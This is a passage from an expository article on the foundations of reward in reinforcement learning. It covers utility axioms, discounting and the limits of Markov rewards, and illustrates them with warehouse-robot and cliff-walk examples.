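Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They offer an alternative, which they trace to work by Meyer (1976) on preferences over time. It keeps memorylessness and adds a condition about coin tosses. In the lift example, one coin toss yields either the corridor and the shop or the yard and the storeroom. Another yields either the corridor and the storeroom or the yard and the shop. Each gives the robot a 50% chance of each route and a 50% chance of each destination, and only the pairing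 differs. The condition requires the manager to be indifferent between the two tosses. The manager with the ice cream isn't, because the first toss has an expected utility of 5.5 and the second has one of 5.75.

Additivity also lets an engineer work out preferences about later parts of a trip from preferences about trips from the start. For the ride from the lift to the shop, the engineer subtracts the utility of getting to the lift from the utility of the whole trip. With the ice cream, this gives 5 − 2 = 3 for the corridor and 7 − 1 = 6 for the yard. Each difference is the utility of the ride times a multiplier that the engineer does not yet know.

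### Path-obliviousness

In chess, a win counts the same regardless of the moves that led to it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give freestyle swimming and tennis as examples of activities in which only the result matters, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving. Swimming fits only if the state includes the elapsed time.

Path-obliviousness lets the manager replace whole stretches of history and not only their beginnings. Suppose A and B start from one state, A′ and B′ start from another, A′ has the same probabilities of final states as A, and B′ has the same as B. Then, for all lotteries C and D and every p,

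pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)D

if and only if

pA′ + (1−p)C ≽ pB′ + (1−p)D

This implies additivity, because changing the past of two lotteries doesn't change their final states. It also implies that any two histories with the same start and end are equally good. To see this, call the histories g and h, and let A = B′ = g, B = A′ = h, and C = D. Independence lets us drop C and D, so the axiom becomes g ≽ h if and only if h ≽ g. By completeness at least one of these holds, so both do.

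If the robot can reach every state from some state s₀, preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and path-obliviousness if and only if there is a function φ of states, the potential, such that

u(h) = φ(end of h) − φ(start of h)

To construct the potential φ, set φ(s₀) = 0 and let φ(s) be the utility of any history from s₀ to s, since all such histories are equally good. If h runs from s to s′ and g leads from s₀ to s, additivity gives u(g·h) = u(g) + u(h), so u(h) = φ(s′) − φ(s). Conversely, if utility has this form, changing the starting state shifts both sides of a comparison equally and leaves the preference unchanged. The potential is unique up to a positive factor and a constant. Potential-based shaping, covered in a later section, uses differences of the same form to change a reward.

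The preferences of the manager from the first section are not path-oblivious, because a delivery is worth 8 by the short route and 6 along the top row. They are additive, so additivity does not imply path-obliviousness.

In the robot and lift example, the three axioms determine the following comparisons. Each entry gives the trip that must be at least as good as the other.

| Trips | Memorylessness | Additivity | Path-obliviousness |
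|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor–shop or corridor–storeroom | Corridor–shop | Corridor–shop | Corridor–shop |
| Yard–shop or yard–storeroom | Yard–shop | Yard–shop | Yard–shop |
| Corridor–shop or yard–storeroom | Not settled | Corridor–shop | Corridor–shop |
| Corridor–shop or yard–shop | Not settled | Corridor–shop | Equally good |
| Corridor–storeroom or yard–storeroom | Not settled | Corridor–storeroom | Equally good |
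| Corridor–storeroom or yard–shop | Not settled | Not settled | Yard–shop |

Additivity leaves the last comparison open because each trip is better than the other in one half, and the answer depends on which advantage is larger. Path-obliviousness settles it by making the two ways to the lift equally good.

### Exponential utility

Multipliers other than 1 also arise from a common model of caution about money. Let each transition have a payoff x, let G be the sum of the payoffs in a history, and let the manager's utility be

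u = 1 − exp(−aG)

where a is positive. The curve flattens as G grows, so the manager turns down fair gambles, and a larger a means more caution. If the first payoff is x and the rest of the history has total G′ and utility u′, then

u = 1 − exp(−ax)exp(−aG′)
= 1 − exp(−ax)(1 − u′)
= [1 − exp(−ax)] + exp(−ax)u′

This is the memoryless form, with a reward of 1 − exp(−ax) and a multiplier of exp(−ax).

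With a = ln 2, a payoff of 1 has a reward of ½ and a multiplier of ½. Two payoffs of 1 are worth ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, which matches 1 − exp(−2 ln 2). A payoff of −1 has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 2. A multiplier m below 1 can be interpreted as a probability 1 − m that the task ends, but a multiplier of 2 can't, because that probability would be −1.

The manager prefers a guaranteed payoff of 1, worth ½, to a coin toss between 0 and 2, worth ⅜. Earlier payoffs multiply the difference between these two values by a positive number, so the manager has the same preference however much the robot has already earned.

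The reward here differs from the payoff, and adding up the rewards without the multipliers would lead to bad decisions. Two payoffs of 1 have rewards that sum to 1, while a single payoff of 3 has a reward of ⅞, so a robot that maximized the plain sum would choose a total payoff of 2 over a total of 3. With the multipliers, the sums equal the utilities, ¾ and ⅞, and the robot chooses the payoff of 3. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) uses the same algebra to replace the sum with a product. Since 1 − u is the product of the multipliers, maximizing expected utility means minimizing the expected product.

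Most other kinds of risk aversion are not memoryless. If utility is the square root of the total, a manager with nothing prefers a guaranteed 3, with a utility of 1.73, to a coin toss between 0 and 8, with an expected utility of 1.41. A manager who already has 100 prefers the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 10.20 against 10.15 for the guaranteed 3. People often show this pattern, taking more risks as they get richer.

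Suppose utility is a smooth increasing function f of total reward. Memorylessness requires f(x + G) = r(x) + m(x)f(G), and differentiating with respect to G gives f′(x + G) = m(x)f′(G). Adding x to the total therefore multiplies the slope of f by a factor that doesn't depend on G. Only a constant or exponential slope has this property, so f is linear or exponential.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a broader result for tasks of fixed length without discounting. They consider every continuous way of scoring the probability distribution of the total reward, including scores that are not expected utilities. Dynamic programming can optimize exactly, in every environment, only the scores that rank policies by the mean or by an exponential utility. Their proof shows that any score that can be optimized this way must satisfy independence,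 and that adding a fixed amount to two distributions of the total must never reverse their ranking. The second property is a version of memorylessness for totals.

This no longer holds if we discount the payoffs before taking the exponential. With a = ln 2 as before and a discount of ½ per step, a certain payoff of 1 now is worth 0.5, and an even chance of 3 or nothing is worth about 0.44. If a step with no payoff comes first, the certain payoff is worth about 0.29 and the gamble about 0.32, so the preference reverses. Marthe and colleagues explain that dynamic programming can still solve the problem, but it has to use a different exponential at each step, and the best action in a state may change over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead restricts the search to policies that do not change over time, and proves its greedy policy optimal only within that class.

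### How the axioms relate to temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues state two equivalences. The first is that, under the vNM axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference when γ(t) can be any non-negative number. As the previous section showed, temporal γ-indifference amounts to the equation u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). If γ(t) is positive, the equation implies that prepending t to lotteries preserves their ranking. Conversely, memorylessness yields the same equation by the uniqueness argument above.

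The equivalence makes violations easier to find, because we only need to look for a preference that reverses. The manager from the previous section values a delivery at 10, or at 4 after the wet square, and each extra move at −1. Suppose the robot can either stop or make seven more moves and then deliver. Delivering is normally worth 10 − 7 = 3, so the robot should deliver, but after the wet square it is worth 4 − 7 = −3, so the robot should stop.

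The first equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0, because temporal γ-indifference then makes t·A and t·B equally good for all A and B. Since t·B ≽ t·A, memorylessness would imply B ≽ A, even if the manager strictly prefers A to B. Memorylessness can therefore hold only if the manager is indifferent between all histories. The published theorem allows γ(t) to be 0, but its proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the theorem is correct with that restriction.

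The exception matters because Bowling and colleagues use a discount of 0 to end a task. In the 2022 framework, the environment ends the task, so there are no continuations left to compare. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) instead amends the axiom to require that each event either preserve every preference between continuations or make all continuations equally good. Events of the second kind are terminal and have a multiplier of 0. With this version of memorylessness, the first equivalence holds for every γ(t) ≥ 0.

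The second equivalence is between additivity and temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every transition t. The equivalence is true, but the published proof that additivity implies γ(t) = 1 is incomplete. It derives memorylessness from additivity and then applies the first equivalence, which shows only that some multiplier γ(t) exists. The coin-toss argument of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh supplies the missing step. It shows that ½(t·h) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½h, which is temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for the continuations h and ε, the empty history.

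The Markov Reward Theorem limits γ(t) to numbers from 0 to 1. Under that limit, neither temporal γ-indifference nor the original memorylessness axiom implies the other. A "stop" action with a discount of 0 satisfies temporal γ-indifference but violates memorylessness. A cautious manager with exponential utility satisfies memorylessness but violates temporal γ-indifference, because any transition that loses money has a multiplier above 1.

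## Discounting and endless histories

In the last two sections, the discount could differ from one transition to the next, but most reinforcement learning algorithms use a single number for every step, such as 0.99, often in tasks that never end. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat this number as part of a person's preferences, measuring how willing they are to give up something now for something later. Engineers often treat it as a setting to tune, because a discount below 1 keeps endless sums finite and makes the standard algorithms converge. Whatever the reason for choosing it, the number is part of the goal, since the warehouse robot changed its route once we discounted its rewards.

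### What a constant discount assumes

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered a planner who ranks endless programs of consumption whose outcomes are certain. The central postulate, stationarity, requires that if two programs start with the same consumption, deleting that first period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. The other postulates require utility to be continuous and to respond to changes in consumption, rule out complementarity between periods, and assume that a best and a worst program exist. Koopmans proved that, at least for broad classes of programs, such a planner must be impatient, preferring to have better consumption earlier.

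Impatience alone does not imply a constant discount factor. Suppose also that the utility of a program is a sum, v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + v₃(c₃) + …, with one function for each period's consumption. Stationarity means that putting the same first period before every program does not change their ranking, so v₂(c₁) + v₃(c₂) + … must rank programs exactly as the original sum does. Two such sums with the same ranking can differ only by a positive factor β and a constant. Up to constants, v₂ is therefore βv₁, v₃ is β²v₁, and so on. β must be below 1 for the endless sums to converge.

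This argument assumes that the weight on the second period doesn't depend on what happened in the first. In the Markov Reward Theorem it can, because the weight is γ(t₁). We can isolate the missing condition with the kind of coin toss used in the previous section. Let s and t be two transitions and A and B two continuations, and suppose the manager is always indifferent between

½(s·A) + ½(t·B) and ½(s·B) + ½(t·A)

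The recursion for u implies that the expected utilities of these tosses differ by ½(γ(s) − γ(t))(u(A) − u(B)). Unless the manager is indifferent between all histories, this difference is zero for all A and B only if γ(s) = γ(t). If we also allow the empty history in place of s, the discount must be 1, which gives the plain sum. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) instead states temporal γ-indifference with one fixed γ for all transitions and calls this axiom Fixed Discount Indifference.

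A discount can stand for the chance that a task continues, so a constant risk of shutdown would justify a constant discount. For example, a 1% chance of a permanent power failure after every step corresponds to γ = 0.99. If crossing the wet square makes a failure more likely, the discount has to depend on the transition. Bowling and colleagues point out that ordinary tasks that end don't have a constant discount either, because the discount drops to 0 at the end.

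Preferences can also change while the discount stays fixed. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) asks what justifies a public institution committing to fixed discount rates when its tastes change with its decision makers. Webb answers with an axiom of time tradeoff invariance, which separates the discounting of future utilities from changes in the utilities themselves.

### Adding risk

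Koopmans's postulates concern programs without uncertainty, but a robot's future is uncertain. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to lotteries and obtained stronger results about both impatience and the form of the utility function. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) covers the case in which the probabilities are not given. In that case, a strong version of stationarity yields discounted expected utility, while a weaker version allows for people who dislike not knowing the probabilities.

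Matthew Sobel's "Ordinal dynamic programming" (1975) ranks policies without assigning them numerical utilities, so its theory has no discount factor. It assumes that preferences between plans stay consistent as the plans unfold, and that transitivity extends to infinite chains of comparisons. From these assumptions, Sobel proved a policy improvement theorem, which gives conditions under which improving a policy one step at a time leads to a better policy overall.

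His later work concerns random streams of payoffs. A 2013 theorem uses four axioms: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, at least one strict preference, and a condition called decomposition. They imply that there are unique discount factors for which comparing streams amounts to comparing their present values, which are discounted totals. If the preferences also have a vNM utility function, it must be risk neutral, so a certain payoff of 100 is as good as an even chance of 200 or nothing. Sobel (2024) traces risk neutrality to the converse of decomposition. Without the converse, the four axioms still imply discounting but not risk neutrality.

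### Preferences over prospects

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what discounting is required by rationality alone. Preferences are over "prospects", which are pairs (s, Π) where s is a state and Π is the possibly time-varying policy the agent follows from s.

Pitis rejects bare histories because the uncertainty that made a decision good or bad has already been resolved in them. Suppose the warehouse robot crosses the wet square and happens not to slip. It is unclear whether to judge this history by the quick delivery or by the risk the robot took. To judge the risk, we would need to know what the robot would have done after a slip, which the history doesn't show. Bare policies are also hard to compare, because one policy may be better than another in one part of the world and worse elsewhere, so we cannot rank them without knowing where the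 agent is.

Bowling and colleagues can answer the objection to histories by representing the risk as a lottery that includes both the broken parcel and the quick delivery. This works if the manager cares about risks only because of their possible outcomes. Prospects have a drawback too, because an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start in the same state. To compare prospects that start in different states, Pitis imagines a designer behind a "veil of ignorance" who chooses without knowing which state the agent will start in, but concedes that there is no obvious way to elicit such preferences in practice. An engineer can at least ask a manager to compare pairs of short histories.

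Pitis also assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on earlier history. There are seven axioms. The first four are the vNM axioms for lotteries over prospects, in terms of strict preference: asymmetry (two lotteries cannot each be strictly better than the other), negative transitivity (if p isn't better than q, and q isn't better than r, then p isn't better than r), independence and continuity. The other three are:

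5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce identical behaviour from s, the agent is indifferent between them there.
6. Dynamic consistency: if the agent takes action a in state s, it prefers to continue with Π rather than Ω before acting if and only if it does so just after acting.
7. Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows.

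In axiom 6, "just after acting" means before the agent learns which state comes next. Π can therefore be better than Ω on average over the possible next states without being better in each. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a weaker consistency axiom, which requires that if one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is at least as good now. Its framework has a last period with given values, so it doesn't need an axiom about endless time.

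Pitis proves that the axioms yield the recursion given earlier for prospects, with a reward R(s, a) and a positive discount Γ(s, a) for each state and action. The uniqueness argument for memorylessness also works here, with dynamic consistency as the assumption instead. The proof does not show that Γ is constant or less than 1.

### A walk along a cliff

Pitis illustrates this with a walker who follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. The walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The table gives the utilities of some plans and the values we get if we try to reproduce those utilities with γ = 0.9.

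| Plan | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |

We find the fixed-discount rewards from the plans that delay a jump by one step. On the middle path, a step followed by a plan worth 80 must be worth 70 in total, so the step has a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path, the reward is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Walking on the high path forever is then worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 and walking on the middle path forever is worth −20, which reverses their order.

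A different constant discount wouldn't help. The rewards would be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path, a difference of 10(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ gives the difference over an endless walk, so "middle forever" is always 10 ahead, when it should be 50 behind. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which path is ahead.

A variable discount fits all seven plans. In Pitis's solution, a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. "High forever" is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and "middle forever" is worth 0. Delaying a plan worth 70 by one step on the high path gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and delaying a plan worth 80 by one step on the middle path gives 0.875 × 80 = 70. The other steps have a discount of 0.9, with rewards of 10 for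 walking on the low path, −10 for jumping down to it, and −2 for jumping from high to middle. The walker's preferences satisfy all seven axioms, so irrationality doesn't explain why a constant discount fails here.

### Matching only the best policy

The fixed-discount column is correct for the best plan from each path, and for plans that depart from the best one for a single step. Pitis proves that this is always possible. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, exactly one reward function gives every state and action its correct utility under optimal play:

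R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

Here U*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following the optimal policy, and U*(s′) is the utility of following that policy from the next state. Pitis calls the result the "optimizing MDP" (Markov decision process). An agent that solves it perfectly will act according to the preferences.

This is of limited help to a designer, because the formula for the reward always contains U*, the utility under optimal play. The designer must therefore have solved the whole problem before writing down any reward. With γ = 0, for example, the reward for an action is its utility under optimal play. The reward also depends on the environment. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. A walker on the high path should now stay there, for a utility of 50, because jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2 +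 0.9 × 0 = −2. Under the old fixed-discount rewards, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the walker jumps. An agent that had not yet discovered the way down would make the same mistake even without the rockfall.

One might hope that an agent which comes close to the best value also comes close to the best utility. Pitis gives an exact formula for the difference between the two. For a policy that keeps the walker on one path with discount Γ, it reduces to

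utility = value + (γ − Γ)/(1 − Γ) × (best value − value)

In the optimizing MDP, staying on the high path falls short of the best value by 70 − (−30) = 100, and staying on the middle path also does so by 80 − (−20) = 100. The correction is 0.4/0.5 × 100 = 80 for the high path and 0.025/0.125 × 100 = 20 for the middle one, so the true losses of utility are 100 − 80 = 20 and 100 − 20 = 80.

### Discounts above 1

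Pitis credits Meyer (1976) and Epstein with an argument that no discount can exceed 1. Suppose some step has a discount above 1, the agent could repeat it forever, and every endless history has a utility within fixed bounds. The step's reward must be 0, or the endless repetition would have no finite utility. But then repeatedly putting the step before another history with a nonzero utility multiplies that utility without limit, which contradicts the bounds.

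The argument needs preferences over every endless history, including impossible ones. Pitis objects that a chess player needn't have an opinion about a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. In a variation on the cliff example, a walker who tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path. Each attempt has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. If the walker jumps to the low path after a slip, the utility x of this plan satisfies

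x = 25 + 1.2(½x + ½ × 80)

so x = 182.5. A walker who never slipped would collect 25 + 30 + 36 + …, which has no finite total, but the probability of never slipping is zero. Staying up for one more step multiplies later utility by 1.2 and happens half the time, so its expected weight is 0.6. This is the long-run discounting that horizon continuity demands.

Horizon continuity matters even more for agents that choose partly at random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, extends the framework to agents that pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β favours the better actions more strongly. The value of a choice then includes a bonus for having options, which discounts above 1 can magnify without limit if β is too small. Suppose an agent can either stop, which is worth 0, or pay 1 for another turn with a discount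 of 1.5. The value V of this choice must satisfy

V = (1/β) log(1 + exp(β(1.5V − 1)))

which has a solution only if β is at least about 0.95. Horizon continuity rules out the example, because the utility of taking n turns and then stopping falls without limit as n grows.

### Ahead from some step on

Horizon continuity also excludes the case of the robot that could wait at the lift without penalty. Waiting n steps and then riding to the shop is equally good for every n, but waiting forever achieves nothing, so the utilities don't converge to its utility as n grows. When the axiom holds, repeating the first step of an optimal policy once more never makes it worse, and taking the limit extends this to repeating it forever. So if any policy is optimal, one that doesn't change over time is optimal too. Sobel's assumption about endless chains supports the same conclusion without utilities. Pitis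 says that undiscounted tasks with an end also satisfy horizon continuity, but this is true only if every policy ends the task.

Bowling and colleagues avoid assigning utilities to endless histories. They rank one policy above another if its total reward is higher from some step onward. Without discounting, this rule ranks a policy with a higher average reward above one with a lower average. Suppose policy A spends 100 steps reorganizing the warehouse for no reward and then earns 3 per step, while policy B earns 2 per step from the start. After n steps, A has 3(n − 100) and B has 2n, so A is ahead from step 301 onward. In general, if A has the higher average, the gap between their totals, divided by n, approaches a positive number, so the gap must eventually become positive and stay positive.

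The rule also distinguishes between some policies with the same long-run average. A policy that earns 5 once and then 2 per step has the same average as one that always earns 2, but its total stays 3 ahead. Bowling and colleagues show that when the averages are equal and the difference in total reward converges, the rule ranks the policy that stays ahead higher. It therefore doesn't match the preferences of a manager who cares only about the long-run average and would be indifferent between the two.

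Some policies cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose one policy has rewards of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, …, so that its running total alternates between 1 and −1, and another always has a total of 0. The first is ahead after every odd step and behind after every even one, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. The preferences over policies are therefore incomplete, even though they are derived from the manager's complete preferences over lotteries. The theorem still holds, since the goal and the reward leave the same pair unranked, but there may be no best policy.

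Even with discounting, the rule can disagree with the usual discounted objective. With γ = 0.5, the reward sequences 1, 0, 0, … and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … both have a discounted value of 1, so the usual objective ranks them equally. After n steps, however, the first has a value of 1 and the second has 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The rule ranks the first strictly higher because it is always ahead.

As a result, continuity can fail for policies. Suppose the manager must choose between the rewards 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … and a gamble that gives a single immediate reward of 2 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 2p after any number of steps. It is always ahead if p is at least ½, and it eventually falls behind if p is less than ½. No p makes the manager indifferent, even though the preferences over finite lotteries satisfy continuity. Strictly preferring the early reward makes sense if someone may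 stop the robot at an unknown time. If the manager wants to value the whole endless sequence, taking a limit is better.

### Tasks that never restart

Some researchers would stop using the discounted objective in continuing tasks. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounting favours short-term gains and approximates long-run performance only when the discount is very close to 1, and that such a discount slows learning. In the example above, a discounted agent prefers the reorganized warehouse only if γ¹⁰⁰ × 3 > 2, so γ must exceed about 0.996. With that discount, a standard update is guaranteed to shrink errors by only 0.4%, so halving them can take 173 updates, compared with 7 when γ = 0.9. If the reorganization took longer, γ would have to be even closer to 1.

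*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting a "mathematical hack" and warns that it can keep a planner from ever reaching its goal. For example, suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 per step if it drives in circles, or a single cost of 12 if it goes to its goal and stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever has a total cost of only 10, so the robot keeps circling. The paper points to two alternatives, which are to give the agent an action that ends the task and stops further costs if there is a goal, and to minimize the average cost per step if there isn't.

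In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) keep the discount but change where it starts. They study agents that must keep learning in a world they cannot reset. The agents' goals still satisfy temporal γ-indifference, so a Markov reward still represents those goals, but Bowling and Elelimy reject measuring success by the expected return discounted from the first step. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 100 counts for only about 0.00003 times as much as the same reward at step 1, so an experienced agent's actions would barely affect this measure.

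Instead, they treat the situation after each step as a new world in which discounting begins again. At each step they compare the agent's expected return from there with the return it would have had under some systematic change to its policies, such as always using one fixed policy. They average these differences over time. An agent is "hindsight rational" with respect to a set of changes if its average regret for not making each change approaches zero. Restarting the discount gives every world equal weight. In a long run with γ = 0.9, almost every reward gets a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 across these restarts, so the agent's average expected return is about ten times its average reward.

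Bowling and Elelimy accept that this measure doesn't rank agents. Two agents that behave differently end up in different worlds, and a small regret in one world isn't clearly better than a larger regret in another. Hindsight rationality can therefore test whether an agent adapts well to its own circumstances, but it cannot provide the ranking of policies that a reward must reproduce under the formal reward hypothesis.

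## Tasks defined as orderings of policies

The formal reward hypothesis requires a reward that ranks policies the same way the goal does. So far the goal has been a preference over histories. A manager could also state a goal in terms of policies, by describing how the robot should behave or by saying that one way of behaving is better than another.

If the goal is a single deterministic policy, a Markov reward always exists. One such reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 for any other action. The prescribed policy then has a value of 0, and with any discount above 0, any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches has a negative value. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question "rather trivial" when a task is defined this way.

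This reward restates the policy, so the manager has to know what the robot should do everywhere. It also ranks all other policies by how often they depart from the prescribed one, whatever the consequences. A robot that takes one wrong turn into a fire, ending the task, scores higher than one that wastes three steps and then delivers its parcel. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

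### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward realizes the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one.
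- A partial order on policies. Alice ranks some pairs of policies, or calls them equally good, and leaves other pairs unranked. A reward realizes the task if the values agree with every comparison she makes.
- A partial order on histories of a fixed length. A reward realizes the task if the discounted returns of the histories agree with her comparisons.

Alice knows the environment, which is finite and Markov and includes a fixed discount. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version of the first kind of task, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. For each of the three kinds of task, they find an example that no Markov reward realizes.

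### Two bays and two colours

Suppose the warehouse has two loading bays, which the robot visits in turn whatever it does. At each bay it puts a red or a blue label on a parcel. The manager wants drivers to be able to tell which bay a parcel came from, so the bays should use different colors, in either order. The policy RB uses red at the first bay and blue at the second, and the other policies are named the same way. RB and BR are acceptable, but RR and BB are not. Abel and colleagues use a task of this form and compare it to the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both").

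The proof that no reward realizes it starts from a general fact about value. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with each visit discounted according to when it happens:

d(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(the policy is in s and takes a at time t)

where t counts from 0. The value of the policy is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. In other words, value is linear in the visits.

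The colour of a label does not affect where the robot goes, so the discounted visits to each bay are the same under all four policies. Call them d₁ and d₂. With a discount of 0.9, they are about 5.26 and 4.74. The values are

V(RB) = d₁r(1, red) + d₂r(2, blue)
V(BR) = d₁r(1, blue) + d₂r(2, red)
V(RR) = d₁r(1, red) + d₂r(2, red)
V(BB) = d₁r(1, blue) + d₂r(2, blue)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

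V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can realize the task, even on the looser reading.

Abel and colleagues add that the task remains impossible if the labels affect where the robot goes next, and for any discount. We can prove this by changing one action at a time. Suppose RB and BR both have higher value from the start than RR and BB. If changing RB's colour at one bay improved it, the change would not lower its value from any state. But the change turns RB into RR or BB, which would then be at least as good as RB from the start, contrary to our assumption. So no single change improves RB, and a policy that no single change can improve is optimal. The same holds for BR. Both colours are therefore optimal at both bays, so RR and BB are optimal too, which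 contradicts the assumption that they are worse. The argument also works if the discount varies between transitions, as long as every discount is below 1.

The sum above also shows that the two readings of "acceptable" differ. Suppose the manager accepts any policy that uses red at one bay or more, so that only BB is unacceptable. The stricter reading requires RR, RB and BR to have the same value, but then BB must have that value too. The looser reading can be satisfied with a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue, which gives the three acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and BB a value of 0.

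Skalse and Abate generalize the argument to all sets of optimal policies. If "optimal" means best from every state, a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose only from a given list of allowed actions in each state. "Always move in the same direction" doesn't meet this condition, because if going left everywhere and going up everywhere are both optimal, so is going left in some states and up in others. Markov rewards also can't make a random policy the only optimal one. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is always playing rock.

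### States the robot never reaches

In the other counterexample, the robot never enters the cold store, and the manager accepts only a policy that would turn left there. A second policy would turn right there but is otherwise identical. Both policies produce the same visits from the start state, so every reward gives them the same value.

This failure depends on measuring value from the start state. For a robot already in the cold store, a reward for turning left would make the first policy better than the second. Comparing policies from every state would therefore make this task possible, but the task with the labels would remain impossible.

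Abel and colleagues left a full account of the inexpressible tasks to later work. Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities (1873) gives such an account for strict comparisons in a fixed environment. Suppose Alice lists finitely many pairs of policies and prefers the first of each pair to the second. A reward that agrees with her exists exactly when no lottery over the pairs gives the preferred policies and the rejected ones the same expected visits. No such reward exists for the cold store, because the two policies in its only pair have the same visits. None exists for the labels either, because a coin toss between RB and BR leads to the same expected visits as a coin toss between RR and BB.

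### Finding a reward or ruling one out

Visits also provide a way to compute rewards. The algorithms of Abel and colleagues take an environment and a task as input, and return either a reward that realizes the task or the verdict that none exists. For an order on policies, the steps are:

1. Compute the discounted visits d(s, a) for each policy that Alice mentions.
2. Treat the rewards r(s, a) as unknowns and add one more, a margin ε.
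3. For each strict preference, require the value of the better policy to exceed that of the worse one by at least ε. For each indifference, require equal values.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, no reward realizes the task.

All the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, because otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. For an order on histories, the algorithm counts discounted transitions in each history instead of visits.

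When a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, there may be too many unacceptable ones to list. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are over a trillion deterministic policies. The algorithm therefore compares the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 60 such neighbours. The fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If such a path starts from an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one, it must include a fringe policy. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy, and every acceptable policy is better than the fringe policy, so every acceptable policy is also better than the starting policy.

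The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input includes Alice's list of policies, which can be enormous. The method also requires that rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that if the rewards for an order on policies may only be 0 or 1, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. They prove this by turning logic puzzles into tasks, with rewards of 1 and 0 standing for "true" and "false".

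With several known environments, the algorithm can combine their constraints and look for one reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Abel and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend only on the state, and suspect that it also holds for rewards that depend on the action. An example with the labels shows that it does for orders on policies. Suppose each bay now has a correct colour. The manager ranks a policy with no errors first and one that is wrong at both bays last, and is indifferent between a policy that is always wrong only at the first bay and one that is always wrong only at the second. If the robot visits both bays equally often, the penalty for an error must be the same at each. In an environment where it visits the second bay twice as often, the penalty there must be half the penalty at the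 first, so no single reward works in both environments.

### Experiments on random tasks

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount of 0.95. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

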